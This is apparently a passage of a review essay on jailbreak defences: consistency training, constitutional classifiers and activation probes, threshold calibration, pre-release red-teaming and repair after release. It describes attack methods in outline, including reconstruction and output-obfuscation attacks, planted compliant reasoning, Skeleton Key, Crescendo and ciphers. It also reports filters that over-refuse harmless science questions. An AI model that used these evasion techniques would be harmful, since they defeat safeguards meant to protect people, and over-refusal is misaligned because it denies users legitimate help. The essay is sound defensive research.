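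Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model on its own answers. The developer collects pairs of requests in which the model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one. The current model writes a fresh refusal of each plain request, and the developer fine-tunes it to give the same refusal to the disguised version. WildJailbreak's shared refusals, by contrast, came from an older model. With BCT, a developer who changes the safety policy doesn't have to rewrite the answers by hand.

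Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the internal state just before the model starts its answer. The plain and disguised prompts may not share a single word, but both end with the same few tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. ACT trains the model so that its activations at those tokens match in the two cases. The loss is

L = E[ Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h_θ(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h_θ₀(plain)[ℓ, t] ‖² ],

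where h[ℓ, t] stands for the activations in layer ℓ at shared token t, θ for the parameters being trained and θ₀ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. Circuit breakers, a related method, push the activations of harmful requests towards an unrelated region instead.

On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT was the stronger defence. It reduced the attack success rate on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. Across two test sets, attacks succeeded an average of 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such harmless prompts to the training data would fix this. They left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

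Their test mixed jailbreaks from the training data with new ones and reported a single figure for both, so we can't tell how much of the gain extends to new disguises. They also concede that the method assumes the model already behaves well on plain requests, since a model that answers a harmful request in plain form would learn to answer it in disguise too. A model that learns to ignore irrelevant text may also start to ignore relevant text.

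### Attackers trained on each defended model

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested both methods more severely on five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained each model on 100 ordinary instructions and about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests, with most of the disguises generated by PAIR.

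The static test used 98 new requests with ready-made disguises. For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacker, based on Qwen2.5-7B, against each defended model, using 15 requests and StrongREJECT scores as the reward. The attacker then had 40 attempts at each request, revising its prompts in response to the target's replies. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

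| Model | Static attacks: original / BCT / ACT | Trained attacker: original / BCT / ACT | MMLU: original / BCT / ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2 / 0.0 / 4.5 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 80.7 / 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 18.4 / 0.0 | 100 / 30 / 0 | 80.3 / 79.3 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 51.0 / 2.4 | 100 / 36 / 14 | 60.9 / 58.8 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 14.3 / 11.2 | 88 / 57 / 33 | 69.6 / 69.2 / 66.9 |
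| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 97 / 15 / 0 | 75.9 / 73.5 / 70.1 |

BCT looked perfect on Phi-4-reasoning in the static test, but the trained attacker still succeeded on 15% of requests. ACT did at least as well as BCT on every model, though attacks still succeeded on a third of requests to Gemma.

The attacker was new to each model, but its style of attack was similar to the training disguises because it started from PAIR examples, the source of most of those disguises. It was also a small model trained on only about 1,800 exchanges, so it was unlikely to discover ciphers or rare languages. The results therefore show that ACT resists persistent rewording, but they don't show whether it resists obfuscation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need different training data for very different attacks, and that attackers with access to the model's internals might still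 bypass it.

ACT lowered MMLU scores by between 2.7 and 7.9 points, and the drop was larger than BCT's on every model. The researchers didn't test the jailbreak-trained models on harmless look-alikes, but there is some reason to think the models might refuse them. The researchers calculated the average change that ACT had made to Qwen3-8B's activations and added it to those of the original model. At a high strength, this made the original model refuse every jailbreak, but also 21% of harmless prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B, the strength needed to stop 99% of jailbreaks also made the model refuse 56% of harmless prompts. At half the high strength, Qwen3-8B refused 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts, so the change isn't just a push towards refusing everything, though part of it may be.

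### Reasoning about the written policy

Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason through its written safety policy before it answers. If a user asked for a novel in which a character writes a letter to a bank's customers, the model would work out what the letter is for, recall the rules on fraud and then decide whether to write it.

In principle, this should work on disguised requests even when nobody has listed the disguise. If the model writes out the decoded request in its reasoning, the policy applies as it would to plain text. However, the model has to decode the request and then give an answer that follows from its reasoning.

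OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, so the results for the original version of the model give some idea of how well the method works. Static attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time, the lowest rate among the five original models, but the trained attacker succeeded on 94% of requests. Consistency training on about 100 pairs then cut the trained attacker's success rate to 1%, so a small set of examples could largely close the gap left by the model's reasoning, at least for that style of attack.

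The reasoning can also become a target. Shah and colleagues cite work in which models recognised a request as harmful early on, then gradually reasoned their way to treating it as harmless. Other researchers have attacked models by exploiting the safety reasoning they display, or by lengthening the reasoning until the models become less likely to refuse. On this evidence, Shah and colleagues judge that relying on more reasoning is not fully working.

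The researchers tested the danger directly by replacing a defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the original model that ended in a decision to comply. Most of the BCT models then gave the harmful answer. The ACT models refused at least 98% of the time, probably because ACT acts on the model's state before the reasoning begins. When the ACT version of Qwen3-8B was allowed to continue the planted reasoning, it followed that reasoning for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and it refused in 95% of cases.

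None of these models was a direct test of deliberative alignment. Users of an ordinary chat window also can't replace a model's reasoning. But BCT also trains the model on its full written reasoning, so a similar weakness is plausible. Shah and colleagues suggest combining ACT, which sets the model's state before it reasons, with methods that train the reasoning itself. They have not tested whether the two would reinforce or interfere with each other.

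## Filters trained on adversarial prompts

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a separate classifier around it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they turned to filters at Anthropic because fine-tuning a model on successful attacks didn't generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. A developer can use the same suite of prompts to fine-tune a model or train a filter, but the filter needs a label for each prompt instead of a safe answer. The label depends on whether the request is harmful, even when a harmful request is disguised or a harmless one looks like an attack.

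### Where a filter sits

An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, so it can stop an attack early, but it has to detect a harmful request even when it is disguised. An output filter checks the answer, which may state the harmful content openly even when the prompt didn't. Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, so an output filter has to check unfinished text.

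A filter can also read the model's activations. Wei and colleagues raised the problem that a filter weaker than the model it guards misses whatever it can't decode. Reading the activations may help because the model has already done some of the decoding.

A filter can work better when it reads the prompt than when it reads the answer. When Luo and Han used WildGuard as an input filter, it cut the success rate of five attacks by 80% on average. The same classifier cut it by 71% as an output filter.

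### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's filters start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons prohibits help with obtaining or producing restricted chemicals and permits topics such as household products and school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into a filter as follows:

1. A model without safety training writes requests on each topic in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
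2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. A program disguises the examples by translating or paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, applying known jailbreaks, or combining these.
4. For some versions, a model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.
5. The developer fine-tunes a language model on the labelled examples, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

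The third step uses a suite's attack families to train the filter. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of disguise, more data and larger filters each generally improved detection. Adding more attacks didn't always help, though. The researchers left the fourth step out of a later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the prohibited topics, which made the labels unreliable.

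The examples written from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%. They helped because the researchers compared filters at a fixed false-positive rate, so a filter that gives innocent chemistry questions low scores can use a lower cut-off and catch more attacks.

Anthropic also trained the input filter to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the coded message says. This rule could cover ciphers that nobody has listed, as long as the filter can recognise them as ciphers. It also blocks people who use codes innocently.

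### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 outside red-teamers to attack it. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works for most requests on a subject. Each had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer them. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

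Many of the highest-scoring attempts exploited the grading. Some red-teamers rephrased a question until it was nearly innocent, and others drew out very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected terms. These attempts probably obtained less useful help than their scores indicate.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller filters, a longer list of harmless topics, and rules that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts whose disguises were absent from the filters' training data. The guarded model blocked 95% of them and the unguarded model 14%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The filters also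 increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Human testers therefore spent thousands of hours testing one system, while the low refusal rate comes from a second. The attacks on the second system also didn't adapt to its filters, and the researchers chose its cut-offs to maximise detection on the wider jailbreak dataset they had built, which may make the result look better than it is.

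An average over all traffic also hides the effect on particular users. The filters blocked an extra 3.4% of everyday conversations about chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

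Anthropic acknowledges in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* that a bug bounty on the first system produced one universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their own implementation of the 2025 design. After an average of 27 hours, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

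The attacks exploited the separation between the two filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of the request through harmless material, such as a computer program, and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in metaphors or substitute names, so the answer seems harmless to a filter that checks it without the prompt.

Such disguises usually make the model less capable, but how much varies widely. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions when they were asked plainly, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less.

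Their solution is an exchange classifier, which rereads the conversation as the answer grows and judges the answer in the context of the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the two separate filters. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of it and sent only the exchanges it flagged, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one.

### Filters that read activations

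The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model has already computed. At each token t, the probe calculates

z_t = W · a_t + b,

where a_t is the list of activations from all layers, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A higher z_t means that the exchange looks more harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

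The training labels describe whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty. A harmful answer may begin with several innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score for those too. The researchers average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens to get a smoothed score z̄_t, then weight the training loss at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_t′ exp(z̄_t′ / τ).

With τ set to 1, as in the experiments, a position with a score of 3 counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as one with a score of −2. An innocent opening therefore has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect. This is appropriate because one such alarm would cut off the whole answer.

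On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe almost matched the larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, whereas two separate classifiers were more likely to make the same ones.

In the production version, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares all four systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

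| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The production version uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and one twenty-ninth as much as the 2025 design, though newer models and more efficient software account for part of the reduction.

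The refusal rate improved less than the paper suggests. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the older design in 2025, but the researchers' own implementation of that design refused 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found no universal jailbreak. But if it were as vulnerable per query as the 2025 design, a split between the two at least as uneven as 13 jailbreaks to 1 would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Bounty-programme red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but outside experts found some universal jailbreaks with automated tools and substantial effort.

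### Setting the threshold

These filters produce a score, and the developer decides how high it must be before the system blocks anything. *Beyond AUROC* defines the cut-off as

τ_α = Q_(1−α)({s(x) : x ∈ C}).

C is a set of harmless calibration prompts, s(x) is the filter's score for prompt x, and α is the false-positive rate that the developer will accept. Q_(1−α) is the 1 − α quantile, the value that a share α of the scores exceed. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 5%, the cut-off falls just below the ten highest scores. The filter flags any prompt that scores above the cut-off.

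This keeps the false-positive rate near 5% only if real users write prompts like those in C. The study tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. It set the cut-offs on prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

MTK, the manifold-trajectory method, compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples at each layer of the model. With a false-positive budget of 5%, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. The small calibration set doesn't explain the overshoot, because equally small sets of real prompts gave lower false-positive rates.

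Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms back close to the allowed rate, but it also raised the thresholds and let more attacks through. The linear probe's average detection rate over twelve attack families fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. A detection rate measured with a threshold set on curated prompts can therefore be high partly because the filter flags too many harmless prompts.

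### Good rankings and missed families

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. This measures how well the detector ranks prompts across all possible cut-offs, but a developer uses only one. If every attack in a family scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%, the detector has a high AUROC of 0.94 for that family, but a cut-off with a 5% false-positive rate catches none of the attacks.

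SAA is a family of attacks that add optimised text to the request. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but detected only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. When the false-positive rate rose to 7.6%, detection rose to 100%. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but detected only 0.2% of the attacks.

Translation into Zulu showed a similar gap on Llama 2, with an AUROC of 0.902 but a detection rate of 3.4%. Of the 16 detector-model pairs, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. When the allowed false-positive rate was cut to 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. These were published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

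### Adding one family can weaken another

The obvious fix is to add examples of the missed family. *Beyond AUROC* tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious examples with prompts in the style of SAA, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, it replaced those 200 examples with ordinary harmful prompts. The table gives detection rates as percentages, with the 5% cut-off reset each time.

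| Model | SAA: original / control / SAA examples added | Other eleven families: original / control / SAA examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0 / 0.0 / 70.6 | 61.0 / 55.5 / 56.4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 100 | 78.5 / 78.9 / 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 / 35.7 / 32.4 | 47.2 / 41.7 / 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 / 0.9 / 100 | 56.3 / 55.9 / 49.2 |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the repair worked but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven points. On Mistral, it worsened detection of every family. On Llama 2, detection of the other families fell no more than it did in the control, so the drop there probably had little to do with SAA.

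MTK may be unusually sensitive to such changes because it scores every prompt by comparing it with stored examples. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of disguise generally helped their fine-tuned filters, but a filter can improve overall while getting worse against one family of jailbreaks. They advise developers to check each new version for this problem.

### When attacks are rare

Even a small false-positive rate matters when almost all prompts are harmless. Suppose a filter reads one million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. It detects 90% of the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so only 90 of about 10,100 alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

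π × h / (π × h + (1 − π) × f),

where π is the share of prompts that are attacks, h is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here it is about 0.9%. Detecting all 100 attacks would raise it only to 1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 15%.

If the filter blocks everything it flags, it wrongly refuses almost 10,000 prompts to stop 90 attacks. A developer may accept that to prevent harm from weapons of mass destruction, but probably not to prevent milder harms. The developer can instead use the filter's flags to select prompts for closer checking.

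Suppose the first stage catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts. The second stage then receives 95 attacks and 49,995 harmless prompts, and flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. The system still stops about 90 attacks, but it makes only about 500 false alarms, and the second stage, which uses more compute, runs on only 5% of the traffic.

This calculation assumes that the second stage is no more likely to misclassify the prompts that the first stage got wrong than any others. If both stages tend to flag the same harmless prompts, the second may clear few of them. A probe and a separate classifier suit this arrangement because their mistakes overlap less.

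Luo and Han instead combined filters so that any one of them could block a prompt. This catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. In a two-stage system, the second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the first stage misses. Developers therefore set the first stage's cut-off low. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, but it may still miss unfamiliar ones.

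Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, show how the first stage can fail. Their system puts a classifier that needs little compute, based mainly on the frequency of words and short strings of characters, in front of a neural network. This first stage decided 80% of prompts from familiar sources with nearly its best accuracy. But it confidently labelled 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as harmless, so they never reached the network. Those sources consist mostly of plain harmful requests, which a safety-trained model would often refuse anyway, so the figure probably overstates the danger. Even so, Majhi and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold isn't enough, because the classifier gives these attacks confidently low scores instead of uncertain ones.

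## Testing before release and repairing after it

Developers keep adjusting a model and its filters until shortly before release, and any adjustment can reopen a repaired weakness. So they run the adversarial prompt suite on each new version, then let outside testers attack the version they plan to release. After release, they look for jailbreaks that the suite didn't contain. A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much of this process for the company's flagship model, released in September 2026.

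### Rerunning old attacks

In software engineering, a regression test checks that something still works after a change. For jailbreaks, the developer stores every attack that has succeeded and sends them all to each new version of the model.

Testers need to compare the old and new versions of a model prompt by prompt, because the total number of failures isn't enough to judge the result. Suppose the old version fails on six of 300 stored prompts and the new one fails on nine. Three prompts have got worse if the nine include the original six, but if all nine are different, the new version has repaired six weaknesses and introduced nine new ones. When a prompt's result changes, testers also need to send that prompt several times, since a model's answers vary.

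OpenAI tested Astra together with its filters, focusing on attacks that could work across many tasks. It found no material regressions on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It also tried systematic variations of known attacks, but neither these nor the old cyber jailbreaks succeeded on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits.

OpenAI also ran automated searches for new techniques, which found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added mitigations and continued to test them against adapted attacks. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or describe the mitigations, so outsiders can't tell whether it repaired a few isolated weaknesses or a whole family of them.

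In these searches, the red team had an advantage over real attackers because it could read Astra's private reasoning and the filters' internal policies. One part of the work used about 200,000 A100-equivalent processor-hours, or about 23 years on a single processor. That figure covers running Astra but not the models attacking it.

### Prompts held back from training

Old jailbreaks are a weak test of general robustness because the developer may already have trained against them. OpenAI therefore built another test in which half the prompts came from a held-out attacker, a program that had produced none of the training data. The prompts covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, and OpenAI ran them without the production filters.

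OpenAI published one score per category for both halves together, but these scores still limit the possible results for the held-out half. If a model refuses a share r of all the prompts, its refusal rate on either half must be between 2r − 100% and 2r. The last two columns of the table apply these limits, ignoring sampling error. All figures are percentages of attacks refused.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, all prompts | GPT-6 Astra, all prompts | Sol, held-out half, at most | Astra, held-out half, at least |
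|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 11.6 | 94.6 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 20.6 | 96.4 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 43.2 | 89.4 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 100 | 83.0 |

For biology and moderate violence, Astra must have done far better than its predecessor against the held-out attacker. For cybersecurity, the published figures are not enough to tell whether it did. In the worst case, Astra gave prohibited help in response to 17% of the held-out cyber attacks, twice the overall rate.

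The comparison also exaggerates Astra's improvement. OpenAI had the attackers write prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. A held-out attacker may also use the same disguises as the attackers that supplied the training data. OpenAI doesn't break the results down by type of disguise, so the results give little information about how Astra handles ciphers or rare languages.

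A second test used attackers that conversed with Astra and changed tactics in response to its answers. OpenAI describes them as "quite different" from the attackers used in training. Astra passed only if it resisted all of a given number of attempts. OpenAI again reports an improvement over earlier models, and calls it promising evidence that the robustness generalises.

GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, refused 87.5% of the cyber attacks, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol. But OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

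### Suites that wear out

Once models pass almost every prompt in a test suite, developers can no longer use it to tell the models apart. OpenAI introduced harder safety tests based on real conversations for this reason, and dropped two of its prompt-injection tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes new, harder tests of the model's safeguards. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changes in attackers' behaviour.

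Replacing tests keeps the test suite informative but makes progress harder to follow. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores in its latest card with those in earlier ones. It runs older models on the new tests to allow a direct comparison.

### Giving outsiders time and access

OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations to attack Astra. The testers used an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. This information, which ordinary users don't get, makes weak points much easier to find. The testers submitted their attack records so that OpenAI could reproduce and repair any weakness.

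To rate a jailbreak, OpenAI first checked how much prohibited help it unlocked. If the jailbreak unlocked any, OpenAI then measured how much the disguise had damaged the model's abilities. For cyber jailbreaks, it ran a small part of ExploitBench and then the full benchmark. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

This is a narrower result than finding no jailbreaks at all, because a technique that obtained some prohibited help but badly damaged the answers might not have counted. OpenAI also doesn't name the four organisations in its account of their work, or give their hours, number of attempts or any lesser findings. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues published estimated hours and query counts for the red-teaming of Anthropic's filters, which helped readers judge how hard the testers had tried.

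SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's biological safeguards on harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. In OpenAI's biology tests, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. In biology, then, Astra was better at refusing harmful requests but worse at avoiding unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents it as better than earlier models at both, which may be true of requests in general.

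The most complete outside figures are for prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI testing company that runs competitions to break AI systems, tested Astra on 1,810 injection attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts in OpenAI's internal injection tests. The external figure looks much worse, partly because it allows repeated tries and partly because the attacks are different. Publishing both figures improves on earlier practice. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only relative improvements over earlier models.

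### Deciding whether to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. An internal safety group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

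The company cited the rise in refusals of cyber jailbreaks as one of the improvements, but it didn't say what score would have been too low. It also considered filters, monitoring and access restrictions when deciding whether to release the model, so a single pass mark for the model might not be sensible. But without any pass mark, outsiders can't check whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

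OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and planned to expand access for defenders later. It makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A more detailed voluntary code of practice from 2025 calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking and, with some exceptions, independent external evaluation. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so two developers could both document their testing and release models with very different levels of robustness.

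### Looking for attacks after release

Once a model is public, far more people can attack it than any red team could include. Developers learn which attacks succeed from monitoring, from reports and from continuing to attack the model themselves.

For Astra, OpenAI monitors whole accounts as well as single messages, which can reveal an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking pieces or keeps retrying an attack. If an account crosses a risk threshold, automated systems review it more closely, and a person may review it too. The company may then restrict or ban the account. Anthropic uses offline classifiers, which examine conversations afterwards and can be more powerful than real-time filters because nobody is waiting for an answer.

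Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses and can reveal disguises that the developer's own staff wouldn't think of, but a bounty's scope affects what it finds. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that over 1,000 hours of external testing found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. Even a thorough search for universal jailbreaks might overlook techniques that unlock only a single task.

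Automated attackers can keep searching for weaknesses without waiting for someone to report one. OpenAI uses its own attacker, GPT-Red, to test models and to generate attacks for adversarial training. As OpenAI expanded this training, the share of attempted injections hidden in outside material that its models resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. These figures are weaker evidence than Gray Swan's because OpenAI built the attacker used in both the training and the test.

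### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the findings, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

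ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic complied but disagreed with the government, calling the problem a potential narrow jailbreak. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

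Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter against the technique. If the filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. According to the company, the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The repair also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but The Decoder notes that users had complained about the model's restrictions before the suspension. Anthropic had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the reported technique unlocked only tasks within that margin.

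Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. The company reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants.

The case also shows that a successful jailbreak can have consequences out of proportion to the help it provides. A government order forced the withdrawal of the models three days after they had passed Anthropic's own release process. The company has since promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before release.

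### Rating a reported jailbreak

Anthropic argues that the episode was harder to resolve because nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers rate a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
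- For how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The combined scores produce a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the level if the scale underestimates the danger, for example because no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability is rated level 0 without further scoring. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, Amazon's technique would probably be rated level 0.

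Measuring severity against available tools makes sense for estimating the extra harm from one jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would add nothing. The approach works less well when the alternatives are other companies' models, because if several models will give the same dangerous help, each developer could rate its own jailbreak as adding nothing.

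A common scale would help developers decide what to repair first. Anthropic is forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible Fable 5 jailbreaks. It promises to start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

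### Repairing a family from one example

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, blocking that exact prompt achieves little, since an attacker can reword it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to block similar attacks as well:

1. The developer collects one or more successful examples of the new attack.
2. A language model summarises how an example works and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The researchers call this proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy.
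3. The developer fine-tunes an input filter on the examples, the new variants and ordinary harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's cut-off to keep the refusal rate where it was before the repair.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. For each of six attack strategies, they measured success on new prompts of the kind the defence had already encountered and on an unseen, shifted variant.

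| Strategy | Version observed | Shifted variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model keeps rewriting the request | The rewrites also contain translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | It is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | It also asks the model to begin by agreeing |
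| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | It contains more of them |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves gradually towards the request | The user's messages are also in Base64 or have letters replaced by look-alike symbols |
| Cipher | The request is in a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes | It is in Morse code |

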